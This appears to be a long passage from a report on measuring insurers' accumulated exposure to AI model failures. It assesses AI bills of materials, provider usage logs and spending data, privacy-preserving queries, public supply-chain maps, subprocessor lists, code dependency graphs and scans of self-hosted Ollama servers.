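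The first two tests establish only that the format has a place for the information. Of these results, only the 40% figure bears on whether anyone has the information to put there. The interviews are the most revealing for exposure. Practitioners asked for details of how a system is configured and deployed, which are the details an exposure database most lacks. The working group postponed those fields to SPDX 3.1 because they were too complex to capture. Rajbahadur and colleagues say that version 3.1 will also have fields for an agent's identity and capabilities.

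### How complete and accurate are generated AIBOMs?

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest measurement so far. It covers all 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. An OWASP tool generated an AIBOM from each model's page and scored it out of 100 according to how many fields the tool could fill. The average score was 54.3, and the highest was only 68.7.

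| Information | Share of AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Model's name, version and identifier | 100% |
| License | 73% |
| Training or reference datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Degree of autonomy | 0% |

Nearly every AIBOM had text in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than a placeholder, so a buyer who checks only whether the fields are filled in would be badly misled.

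Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. It left the intended-use field empty in all 97,940 documents, although at least some publishers had very likely stated what their models were for. A better generator might find much more. The tool scored perfectly on names because the researchers gave it each model's name. An exposure database needs to start from a product and identify the models inside it, which this study doesn't test. The study also doesn't cover models available only through an API, which have no files on Hugging Face.

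The average score is therefore a poor guide to how useful AIBOMs would be for measuring accumulation. A model loses many points if its publisher hasn't documented its hyperparameters (the settings used in training), but these don't affect who loses service in an outage. A product's AIBOM could score 30 and still list P1.

Accuracy is harder to measure than completeness, because someone has to know the right answers. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) tested a generator on eight open-source projects and graded the 124 fields it produced. They rated 59% perfect and 32% good, with only minor details missing. The tool did best when it copied settings and results from a tracking system that the researchers had added to the projects. It did worse when it relied on a language model to summarize code and documentation, and the language model sometimes made things up. That model was small,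 so a stronger one would probably do better. But the project files often didn't mention the limitations of the project's own AI model, so no generator could have extracted them.

Omissions matter more in an exposure database than clumsy descriptions, and evidence from ordinary SBOMs suggests that AIBOMs may have them. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a study that compared generated SBOMs with the records of the package manager for the Rust programming language and found that the SBOMs consistently listed fewer components. That comparison was possible because the package manager keeps a reliable list of a program's libraries. No such list exists for calls to hosted models, because a developer can put the model's name in a settings file or let customers choose it from a menu. The share of hosted models that AIBOMs miss will be unknown until someone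 compares AIBOMs with the requests that products actually send.

### What a product's documents leave out

An AIBOM describes a product, but exposure depends on who uses it and how. The HelpDesk AIBOM would be the same if S had three customers or 30,000. Firm B might use the chatbot to answer ten questions a day or to take all its orders, and it might let the chatbot pay refunds or only suggest them. Even a perfect AIBOM couldn't record these choices, because S wrote it before B made them.

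The AIBOM can also become wrong even if S doesn't change its product. S's entry, dated March 3, gives the model's version as "latest". If P1 puts a new model behind that name in June, S hasn't changed its own code and has no obvious reason to issue another AIBOM. If the new model has a serious fault, an insurer that searches for the faulty version in July won't find HelpDesk and will wrongly conclude that B is safe. With a downloaded model, a changed hash would reveal the replacement, but S never had P1's file. Agents make the problem worse. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a system may create an agent for one task, give it access to outside tools, and shut it down afterward. A list of components can't show what such a system is doing at a given moment.

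AIBOMs don't list a product's users, but their supporters can reasonably reply that the documents can be joined to customer lists. S, for example, could match HelpDesk's AIBOM with its billing records. S may not want to give its customer list to an insurer, but the insurer can do the matching itself if its policyholders name the products they use, as in the short core record. If 5,000 policyholders use a total of 400 AI products, the insurer needs 400 AIBOMs instead of 5,000 investigations into who runs which model.

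The join works only if every customer gets the same product. S might serve its European customers from a different host, or let large customers choose their own model. It would then need a separate AIBOM for each version of the service, and the insurer would need to know which version B uses. The join also doesn't show the value at stake, because B's monthly bill for HelpDesk is no better a measure of dependence than the cloud bills that cyber insurers used.

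The usual way to keep an AIBOM current is to regenerate it automatically. A developer can run a tool such as AIGen at every release, and some commercial products also draw on live systems. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes one of its own commercial products, an inventory that fills in the AIBOM of an external model with details from the company's gateway, then exports it in either format. If S switched HelpDesk from P1 to P2 in its gateway, a tool like this could update the AIBOM without an engineer having to remember to do it.

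Regenerating the AIBOM can detect the June change only if P1 discloses which exact model answered each request. Otherwise, the tool records "latest" again with a new date, and the new AIBOM looks more current than the March one but contains no new information. An exposure database should therefore store the date someone last confirmed the model's version separately from the date of the AIBOM.

### Who would produce AIBOMs, and why

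Friedman and Leiserson call the practical use of AIBOMs "nascent". Several companies sell tools that create them, at least two open-source projects offer such tools, and more than one large contractor has told the researchers that it already keeps AIBOMs internally. They don't estimate how many AI products have one, and no reliable figure seems to exist. The law encourages AIBOMs only indirectly. According to CISA, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The EU AI Act requires documentation of an AI system's components and data, but not an AIBOM.

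For suppliers, the obstacles are secrecy and the work that documentation takes. An engineer at a startup told Rajbahadur and colleagues that "we usually deprioritise documentation", and regretted it later. Without an agreed minimum set of fields, a supplier can't tell which ones its customers will want, and toolmakers can't tell what to build. Many of the largest model developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the fields on data origin will often stay empty for the most widely used models. This gap is serious for security teams but matters less for an exposure database, which mainly needs the names of the model and its provider. Friedman and Leiserson's shorter list of fields usefully separates the organization that created a model from the one that supplied it.

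Customers and governments can insist on AI bills of materials. Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with contracts that require suppliers to know what is in their AI products and to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of the third-party components in their own software. Such a rule needs no standard format, so it could take effect immediately. However, the records stay with the supplier, so customers have to trust that they exist.

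They think either approach could work, but that each is risky alone. Experts designing a standard that no buyer yet requires could argue for years, and buyers who demand AIBOMs before there is a standard may receive documents that don't match. So they propose doing both on a fixed timetable. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 to put them into procurement rules. Government contracts might therefore not require AIBOMs until about two years after the legislation passes.

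Insurers could borrow the demand-side idea sooner. To measure accumulation, they only need S to list the hosted models HelpDesk can't work without and to tell them when the list changes. They don't need S's full AIBOM, with its datasets and licenses. A large insurer or broker could make the list a condition of covering S, and would then have it for every policyholder that uses HelpDesk.

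## Usage records held by providers and intermediaries

Even if Supplier S refuses to name the model inside HelpDesk, its use of a hosted model leaves records at another company. Each request that S's software sends to P1 identifies an account so that P1 knows whom to bill. Providers and the intermediaries between them and their customers therefore routinely collect much of the information an exposure database needs.

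### What an API call leaves behind

A log entry for a request typically records the account, the model, the time, the volume of text, and whether the model called any tools. Companies measure the volume in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, which are on average slightly shorter than an English word.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) describes the usage log of OpenRouter, a gateway that offers more than 300 models from over 60 providers. Each entry records the time, the model, the company that ran it, the number of input and output tokens, and the response time. It also records whether the user cancelled the request and whether the model had tools to call. The researchers did not see the text of any prompt or response.

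A provider could also learn which tools a model can use, because software that lets a model use tools normally sends a description of each one with the request. P1 could find out that HelpDesk's model can ask for refunds, if it keeps those descriptions and its contract with S allows it to read them.

| Who holds the record | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its direct customers' accounts, models, times, volumes and tool calls | Its customers' customers, and what they do with the answers |
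| Cloud reseller | Much the same, for customers who buy the model through it | Customers who buy directly from the provider |
| Gateway | Requests to many providers, including switches between them | Requests that bypass the gateway |
| Payment company | Who paid whom, and how much | What the AI does, or which model a gateway used |

All of HelpDesk's requests reach P1 under S's account. If P1 receives 40,000 of them in an hour, they could come from one large retailer or from 3,000 dentists. S might attach a code for each user, but only S could match the codes to names. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes the same problem across the industry. Model providers may lack data on deployment, while application developers have the data but may not be free to share it.

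Resale also hides some direct users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. A bank that buys Anthropic's Claude through its Amazon account is Amazon's customer, so a full list of the organizations that pay for Claude would require records from at least four companies.

### What the published data reveal

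Some providers publish statistics from their logs, though they don't publish their customer lists. For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses an AI classifier to sort a sample of conversations and API requests by task, then releases the totals. The March 2026 edition sampled one million conversations from the Claude.ai chat product and the API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic (2026) switched from seven-day samples to continuous sampling in the June edition.

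The API data matter most for exposure, because companies use the API to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's January edition (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 32% of API traffic in November 2025, compared with 24% of use on Claude.ai. Coding alone made up about 44% of API traffic in an edition from the previous year, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. A fault that affected only one of these tasks could therefore reach a lot of traffic, but it might not reach many companies, because the percentages count requests and a few very large customers could be sending most of them. The data also cover only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so they leave out the bank that buys from Amazon.

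The index's automation measure cannot substitute for the human review field, because it does not show whether anyone reads the output before it takes effect. Anthropic classes a use as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, but a lawyer may ask for a contract in a single message and then spend an hour checking it. The measure is also unstable. eWeek put the automated share of business use at nearly eight in ten, but by February 2026 the API share had fallen sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

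The logs are more useful for the model field. Anthropic's larger Opus models served 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but only 10% of conversations in its chat product and its office agent, Cowork. A faulty update to Opus would affect programmers much more than people who use Claude to draft letters.

OpenAI's studies include more information about organizations. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 1 million business customers. *Enterprise signals* (OpenAI, 2026) ranks the company's enterprise customers by the number of tokens its models generated per active user. In June 2026, the top 10% of customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as those in the middle of the ranking. In the top group, 21% of active users used plugins each week, compared with 9% in the middle group. Plugins can connect an agent to company data and tools. These are among the few published figures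 on integrations, but they don't distinguish a plugin that reads a calendar from one that changes customer records.

More than half of active ChatGPT Enterprise users used it for documentation or technical writing in a given week, according to TechInformed, and large shares used it for legal or financial work. An industry's rank depends on which OpenAI product is counted. Manufacturing ranks first for intensity of ChatGPT use but near the bottom for the API, so an insurer would probably be wrong to use the ChatGPT ranking as a guide to automated processes in factories.

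Unlike the providers' own data, OpenRouter's data cover rival models and distinguish each model from the company that runs it. This distinction matters for open-weight models because anyone can download and host them. Such models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025.

OpenRouter's usage data is unlikely to represent businesses well, although Aubakirova and colleagues, who come from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, call it a representative view of how people use language models. Creative roleplay is one of the most popular uses on OpenRouter, but few companies depend on it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* also found that only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI in its data used a routing platform like OpenRouter.

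The information on users is also limited. OpenRouter classified the content of only about 0.25% of requests, all from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. Its classifier read only the first 1,000 characters of each request. The researchers took each user's location from the billing address, so if a Spanish subsidiary's use is billed to its American parent, an analyst trying to find out whom a Spanish court order would affect will miss it.

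The AI Index from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). According to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), 56.8% of these businesses paid for some AI product in October 2026. 44.8% of them were customers of Anthropic, 40.6% of OpenAI and 6.3% of SpaceXAI.

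Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses pay for any AI, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or about half of those that pay for AI, must pay both companies. This overlap is relevant to accumulation, and neither provider could work it out alone. Some of these businesses may be able to switch to the other provider during an outage, while others may use one for coding and the other for customer service, so that an outage at either stops some of their work. Payment records don't show which businesses are in which position.

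Ramp has also begun to divide AI spending by department. In October, engineering accounted for 72% of the spending Ramp could classify, and customer support for 13.3%. These categories are much coarser than Anthropic's tasks, but Ramp's records also include each business's name. Ramp keeps those names private and publishes results by industry and company size.

The index leaves out free tools, AI built into other software, and the intensity of use, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Firm B, which gets its AI through HelpDesk, could therefore pay S every month without being counted as a user of P1. Ramp's customers also aren't a random sample of businesses. A representative survey by the US Census Bureau gives a much lower adoption rate, though its question is different.

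Set against the fields of an exposure record, the four sets of public data look like this:

| Exposure field | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenRouter | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization and sector | Neither | Industry totals | Billing region | Industry and size totals |
| Business function | Detailed tasks | Tasks and departments | Broad topics, from a small sample | Departments |
| Model and version | Model family, in part | Product only | Model | Provider; some groups of models |
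| Supply route | Direct traffic only | Not shown | Model and the company that runs it | Company paid |
| Permissions and integrations | None | Share of users with plugins | Whether a request used tools | None |
| Human review | Weak hints | None | None | None |
| Fallback | None | None | None | A lower limit on firms that pay two providers |
| Value at stake | None | None | None | None |

### Why volume is a poor measure of dependence

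The last row is empty, so it is tempting to use tokens or spending in place of the value at stake, because every provider has exact figures on both for every customer.

Ranking AI deployments by token volume can understate how much a company depends on the smaller ones. Suppose a hypothetical freight company's programmers use a coding agent that processes 500 million tokens a day, and its customs desk uses a model to read shipping documents and assign the tariff codes that trucks need to cross the border. The desk handles 400 shipments a day at 2,000 tokens each, or 800,000 tokens, so coding has 625 times the volume. At $1 per million tokens, the company pays $500 a day for coding and 80 cents for customs. Losing the coding agent for an afternoon would delay some software, but losing the customs model would stop the trucks if nobody else at the company knew the tariff codes.

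Token volume is somewhat informative on average. When Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations, it found that tasks from better-paid jobs generally used more tokens. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens. Wages don't measure dependence either, but with a gap this large, a ranking by tokens could place a pharmacy far too low.

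OpenAI concedes that tokens are "an imperfect measure of business value", since a short answer may be worth a great deal. In June, its coding agent, Codex, produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT at enterprise customers. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) explains that this share reflects both how often people use Codex and how much text its long tasks generate. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 64% of those customers' dependence is on Codex.

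Spending is also very uneven. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of these are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month. An exposure estimate weighted by spending would mainly measure the exposure of that 1%.

The timing of requests may be a better clue. A steady stream of near-identical requests, one for each order or each truck, suggests that a model is part of a process, even if the stream is small. Timing also affects the loss per hour recorded in the database. Tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A single annual figure for an accounting firm's loss per hour would be far too low that week and too high in summer.

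*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) finds that businesses' token use is stable through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, like their card spending in general. Stevens concludes from this that people still direct most AI use. That is plausible for coding, but an unsupervised agent that checks invoices would also be idle on Sundays, because few invoices arrive then. The weekly pattern is better evidence of when an outage would be disruptive than of whether people are supervising the AI.

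### The case for sharing, and what stands against it

Pratt and Tanjaya argue that the public knows far too little about foundation models once they are in use. Companies and governments have focused mostly on checking models before release, which can't show what people do with them afterward. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that providers report usage by region, sector and use case, with particular attention to high-risk sectors, and share information on the applications built on their models. They considered Anthropic's reports an early example to build on, but found in their review of industry practice that providers generally kept such information to themselves.

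They are concerned with the effects of AI on society, but the argument is at least as strong for accumulation. A provider is the only party that can see all its direct customers at once. It has little reason to add up what those customers would lose if it failed, especially if its contracts cap what it owes them. Those who would bear the loss can't calculate the total without the provider's records.

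The objections are still serious. S has probably promised its customers that it will keep their data confidential, and P1 has promised the same to S. Even without any text, a rival could work out from S's monthly volume how fast HelpDesk is growing. Providers also fear that their own figures will be used against them, which Pratt and Tanjaya describe as the legal and market scrutiny that disclosure may bring. If several providers pooled their customer lists, each could see which of its rivals' customers to approach. A complete list of who depends on which model would also help an attacker choose a target.

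Privacy is a smaller obstacle for exposure data than for research on how people use AI, because an insurer can do without the content of conversations. It needs to know only that a company has an account, what kind of process the account supports, and which models it uses. The harder problem is commercial, because the insurer wants the customer's name, which the provider wants to protect.

### Ways to share without handing over the customer list

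The least intrusive remedy is to publish more totals. With Ramp's figures, an insurer of 5,000 businesses could estimate that about 2,240 of them pay Anthropic. It could refine the estimate by industry and size, but it still wouldn't know which businesses those were, and its policyholders might differ from Ramp's customers. Providers could improve such estimates by publishing the number of business customers in each sector and size group, including those who buy through resellers. Customer counts would be safer to publish than token volumes, because spending is so concentrated that a small sector's token total might come almost entirely from one company.

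Outsiders can get answers to their own questions if the provider runs the analysis for them. Anthropic (2026) tried this in the spring with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions for each conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review their findings for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that could help people misuse AI, but could not block results merely because they were inconvenient. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections.

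The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Token counts would not have revealed this. The finding also shows that a provider can derive a measure close to the value at stake from conversations without showing anyone the text.

The pilot also showed how difficult this process is, which Anthropic calls slow and resource-intensive. The results depended on how the questions were worded, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on a public dataset, but it contained more casual use than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories on the real traffic. The pilot covered only Claude.ai and Claude Code, so it excluded API traffic from companies' own products.

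Anthropic has also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. A provider could similarly ask business customers what an hour without the model would cost them and whether they have tested a fallback. It could then link the answers to usage records, check which patterns of use are associated with high reported costs, and estimate the costs for customers who didn't answer.

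The most promising way to measure accumulation is through a narrow query. The insurer sends P1 a list of its policyholders with the hourly value at stake for each. P1 matches the list to its accounts and returns only the number of matches and their total value. The insurer learns its accumulation without receiving P1's customer list. No provider appears to offer this yet.

Such a service would reveal customers' names unless P1 designed it carefully. In the earlier example, firms A and D buy directly from P1, so a query about all four firms returns $14,000 an hour. If the insurer repeats the query without D, it gets $10,000 and learns that D is a customer. A minimum list size wouldn't prevent this, since the insurer can remove one name from a list of 5,000 just as easily. P1 would have to limit repeated queries or add a random error to each answer. On a true total of $3 million an hour, an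 error of up to 5% could be as large as $150,000, usually enough to conceal a firm like D. It would not conceal a firm with $1 million an hour at stake, but the insurer could ask a policyholder of that size directly.

The query also exposes the insurer's own customers to P1. Private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods, partly solves this by letting two parties compute the overlap between their lists without showing each other the rest. A trusted intermediary, such as an industry body or a regulator, could do the matching instead, and Pratt and Tanjaya recommend sharing data with trusted third parties in any case. An intermediary would be an attractive target for attackers, but it could combine several providers' records. At least half of the businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an insurer that added up separate totals from the two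 would count many policyholders twice.

Firm B has no account with P1, so neither method finds it unless S runs the same query against HelpDesk's customers. Neither method shows that D can switch to P2, because the record of that is in D's gateway.

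## Observation from outside: public documents, code and internet scans

An insurer may get no answer from either supplier S or provider P1, but some evidence of who uses which model is public. Companies announce deals, suppliers name their subcontractors in privacy documents, programmers publish code, and some organizations run models on machines that anyone on the internet can reach. An analyst can collect all of this without anyone's permission, but working out what each piece of evidence proves is hard.

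### A map built from news and press releases

Cen and colleagues proposed drawing the AI industry as a graph and filled it in from public documents. They started from 36 organizations that they class as major model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI but also the chipmaker NVIDIA and the data company Snowflake. For each organization, their software runs eight Google searches for every month since November 2022. Each search combines the organization's name with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition" and covers either the whole web or a single news site (TechCrunch, VentureBeat or Yahoo Finance). The software saves up to 60 results per organization per month and downloads the pages it can open.

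A language model then processes each page twice and extracts every relationship between two named actors, with a one-sentence description and a supporting quotation. It assigns each relationship a type, a direction and a status. The types include investment, partnership and provision (one actor supplies the other with something). By October 2026 the collection held more than 13,000 documents and roughly 9,700 actors. For their main analysis, the researchers drop actors that appear fewer than three times and count a relationship as one edge for each month in which a document reports it. That leaves 4,520 actors and 37,472 edges.

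A relationship adds a new edge for each month in which it is reported, so there are far more edges than relationships. There are at least 134 edges between Microsoft and OpenAI alone: 48 months of reported investment, 47 of partnership and 39 of provision. In total, the edges connect at most about 20,200 pairs of actors.

A single document supports 80.1% of the edges, two documents support 11.6%, and three or more support 8.3%. These figures understate the evidence because edges are counted monthly, so a deal that one site reports in March and another in May becomes two single-document edges. But the three news sites named in the searches supply about 45% of all extracted relationships, so much of the map depends on what a few newsrooms chose to cover.

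To check accuracy, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. They confirmed 45 on all five fields they checked: the document's title, the two actors' names, the type and the status. They couldn't verify four, mostly because the page had changed or disappeared. The remaining one listed a completed investment as proposed. One error in 46 checkable cases is a good result, though with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. They didn't check the direction of each relationship, which an exposure database would need to tell the supplier from the customer.

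### What an edge means

An edge in this map shows that a public document reported a relationship. It doesn't measure how much one company uses another's model or what the first company would lose without it. Many edges, such as Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, don't represent a service.

An analyst who wants only working dependencies can keep two of the relationship types, provision and "one-sided dependency", but their arrows point in opposite directions. If a document reports that P1 supplies firm B, the arrow runs from P1 to B, but if it reports that B builds on P1's model, the arrow runs from B to P1. A program that treated every arrow as running from supplier to customer would sometimes record P1 as dependent on B.

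The status field needs similar care, because the 37,472 edges include proposed deals, such as ByteDance's plan to buy $14 billion of NVIDIA chips if the US government allowed the sale. "Established" means only that the relationship existed, or the event had happened, when the document appeared. The dataset excludes reports that a relationship has ended but keeps earlier reports of it.

Even correct edges can mislead when an analyst links them into a chain. Cen and colleagues illustrate their data with part of the tree of companies downstream of OpenAI. Adobe and LATAM Airlines appear two steps below OpenAI because OpenAI offers its models through Google Cloud, which supplies models to both companies. But the source for the second step is about Google's own models. Judging from the descriptions, 15 of the 16 second-step links in the tree concern something the middle company made itself. Only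 the link from Microsoft to Ant Group, which buys AI models through Microsoft's cloud, could plausibly involve an OpenAI model. An insurer that used this tree to estimate the effect of an OpenAI outage would badly overstate it. Giving each model its own node would remove the error.

### Concentration and completeness

The map will probably be best known for its figures on concentration. They rely on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's share of the reported relationships. The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equally connected companies that would give the same index.

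| Part of the network | Companies | Share held by the top 10% | HHI | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Provision | 1,705 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

Reported relationships are therefore very unevenly distributed, most of all for computing and models. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that they count relationships, not market strength, and expect that weighting companies by revenue would show even more concentration. Neither measure is enough to assess accumulation, because a provider could have few announced partners and still run the model that thousands of payment systems use.

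They also infer from the last row that the map of the model business is fairly complete, because the figure there, 27.6, is less than the 36 providers their search started from.

A low 1/HHI doesn't show that the search was close to complete. Suppose three providers have 600, 300 and 100 customers. Their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, so 1/HHI is about 2.2. A search that missed 90% of the customers at random would find about 60, 30 and 10 of them, which leaves the shares and the index the same. A search that found only the first provider's customers would lower 1/HHI to 1 and, by the researchers' reasoning, would look more complete, even though it missed two of the three providers. The index depends only on the relationships that the search found. The researchers' search may also have lowered it artificially, because every query named one of the 36 organizations and so favored documents about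 them. The provision network, which matters most for exposure, has a 1/HHI of 39.7 and would fail the same test.

Judging the map's completeness requires an independent count. One exists for OpenAI, which has more than 1 million business customers. The map has 311 provision links for OpenAI, including links to its own suppliers. Even if every link led to a different customer, the map would include only about 0.03% of OpenAI's business customers.

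Cen and colleagues set out to map the industry's structure, not its customer lists, and they state that the map is incomplete. Its coverage could also be better by value than by number. Commercial databases of ordinary supply chains cover "a very small fraction of links", according to *Reconstructing supply networks* (2023), whereas tax records can cover virtually every firm in a country. But *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* (2023) reports that the firms in one such commercial database, FactSet, accounted for about 16.4% of the world's gross output in 2014, because most of them were listed companies. The AI map probably has a similar bias toward large, well-known companies. It finds those that announce their AI deals, such as airlines, banks and consultancies, and misses small customers, such as a dentist who pays for HelpDesk by credit card.

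Even large companies leave a lot out of their public documents. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) examines AI disclosures in companies' annual reports. Only 29.2% of the reports that mention AI name a vendor. Among the 2025 reports, 98 name Microsoft, 47 Google, 42 Amazon and 38 OpenAI, and another 65 mention an outside provider without naming it. A report that names Microsoft doesn't show which models the company uses, because Microsoft sells other developers' models as well as its own.

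### Lists of subprocessors

Supplier S may refuse to tell an insurer which model HelpDesk uses and still name the model's provider on its own website. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a company that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's written authorization before it passes the data to another company, called a subprocessor. If the authorization is general, the company must tell the customer before it adds or replaces a subprocessor, and the customer may object. *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (2022) sets out these duties. The law requires this notice only to customers, but many suppliers give it by keeping a public list online. Like an AI bill of materials, such a list is the supplier's own declaration, but here the supplier has a legal reason to keep it up to date.

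Subprocessor lists can reveal indirect dependencies that a buyer is unlikely to guess. Google's *Big Sur AI Subprocessors* (2025), which covers one of its AI products, names OpenAI and Microsoft Azure for "large language model inference" (running a model to produce answers). A company that bought this product would probably tell its insurer that it depends on Google, so the insurer would not count the company in its exposure to OpenAI.

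The list doesn't show whether the product needs both companies or can switch between them. Azure also hosts OpenAI's models, so the two entries could refer to the same model, in which case a faulty update would reach the product by both routes. An analyst should record both edges and mark the relation between them as unknown.

Nightfall AI, a data security company, checked the lists that well-known software suppliers publish of the companies they use. It found OpenAI on the lists of Asana, ClickUp and Coda, among others, and both OpenAI and Anthropic on Notion's. The findings are undated and some have probably changed, but they show that one person with a browser can find the edge from a provider to a product that thousands of companies use. Nightfall AI left out entries for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and warned that many of the suppliers could also be using AI through those companies'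 clouds. The method's biggest weakness is that an entry for Amazon Web Services might mean that a supplier stores files there, runs Claude there, or both.

Providers publish lists too, and these point to common dependencies further upstream. The April 2025 list from OpenAI (2025) names Okta as authenticating users of its API and of the business and education versions of ChatGPT. If Okta's service failed, customers might be unable to log in even though every model was working, and an insurer could not identify this risk from a list of model providers.

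An insurer can use subprocessor lists to find suppliers whose products handle personal data, but it still has to match each product to the policyholders that use it. The lists omit products that handle no personal data, such as one that reads only sensor data from wind turbines. They also don't show which model a supplier uses if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines. Firm A, which uses P1 directly for its own business, has no reason to publish a list unless it also handles data for others.

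False entries arise mainly because a list can include companies that may receive data but don't. OpenAI marks one identity service as used only if the customer chooses it. Nightfall AI found that GitLab's entry for OpenAI related to a feature still in testing. A customer that has never turned on such a feature would lose nothing in an outage.

### Code, packages and model repositories

Where developers publish their work, an analyst can trace dependencies between pieces of software instead of between companies. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) is an early map of this kind, linking datasets, models and applications. By March 2023 it covered 262 of these assets from 63 organizations, and 356 dependencies, such as the reliance of Microsoft's Bing on GPT-4. Mapping individual assets would have prevented the mistake about Adobe. But only 70 of the assets were applications,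 and annotating assets one by one is too slow for a market with millions of business users.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, were able to study many models by limiting themselves to one platform. They collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers can tag a model with the name of the one they built it from. The researchers used these tags to assemble family trees. The tree of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Thirteen of its 18 direct descendants are quantizations, compressed copies that need less memory, and the other five were trained further.

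If a serious flaw were discovered in Granite 3.1, these trees would show which other models may have inherited it. But they rely on developers' own statements. If a developer omits the tag, a derivative looks like an original and appears not to have inherited the flaw. Only about 67% of the models have a model card, the page that describes a model and its uses, and the cards tend to get shorter and more formulaic with each generation. The documentation is therefore weakest for derivatives, which may be the versions that companies run.

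Software libraries are easier to trace, because a program normally has to declare a library before a package manager will install it. Services such as Libraries.io gather these declarations from many package managers, as *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) explains. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) uses such declarations to trace a representative set of AI software. General-purpose components shared by every layer of that software make up 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the projects themselves. A compromise of one of these components could therefore affect software from many otherwise unrelated companies.

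The graph includes only what package managers can resolve, so, like an ordinary SBOM, it leaves out the hosted models that a program contacts while running.

*Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) partly closes the gap for agents. It examines skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular task, and traces the software packages, outside services and other skills they depend on. One skill, for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95, declares three other skills and no packages. Following those three leads to 1,938 components, 1,754 of them packages. A company that approved the skill based only on its declared dependencies would have seen almost none of what it was installing. Nearly a third of the skills with dependencies lead into a loop of skills that depend on one another.

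None of these graphs counts deployments. Download counts don't measure them either, because one company's automated tests may fetch the same model 200 times a day, while another company may download it once and copy it to 1,000 machines. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, but its download total can't show whether thousands of companies rely on it or a few automated systems keep fetching it.

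Imports, the lines of code that load a library, are weak evidence too. A programmer may have tried P1's library once and never removed the line. Many companies' servers also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a program that imports OpenAI's library may be sending its requests to a different provider. This method finds only deployers that publish their code, mostly software companies, researchers and hobbyists. It misses the bank that screens payments for fraud, because the bank keeps its code private.

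### Scanning the internet for self-hosted models

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may not appear in any provider's logs or on any subprocessor list, but outsiders can sometimes find the machines. Much of the research concerns Ollama, a popular program for running models, which answers requests on a particular port without requiring a password. If the owner has left that port open to the internet, anyone can query the server for a list of its models.

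In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned all of IPv4, the internet's older address system, for Ollama servers almost every day for a year. They recorded each server's models and Ollama version but never sent it a prompt. An average of 13,254 servers answered per day. Over the year, they found 152,137 different addresses, more than nine times the 16,059 that were live on the last day.

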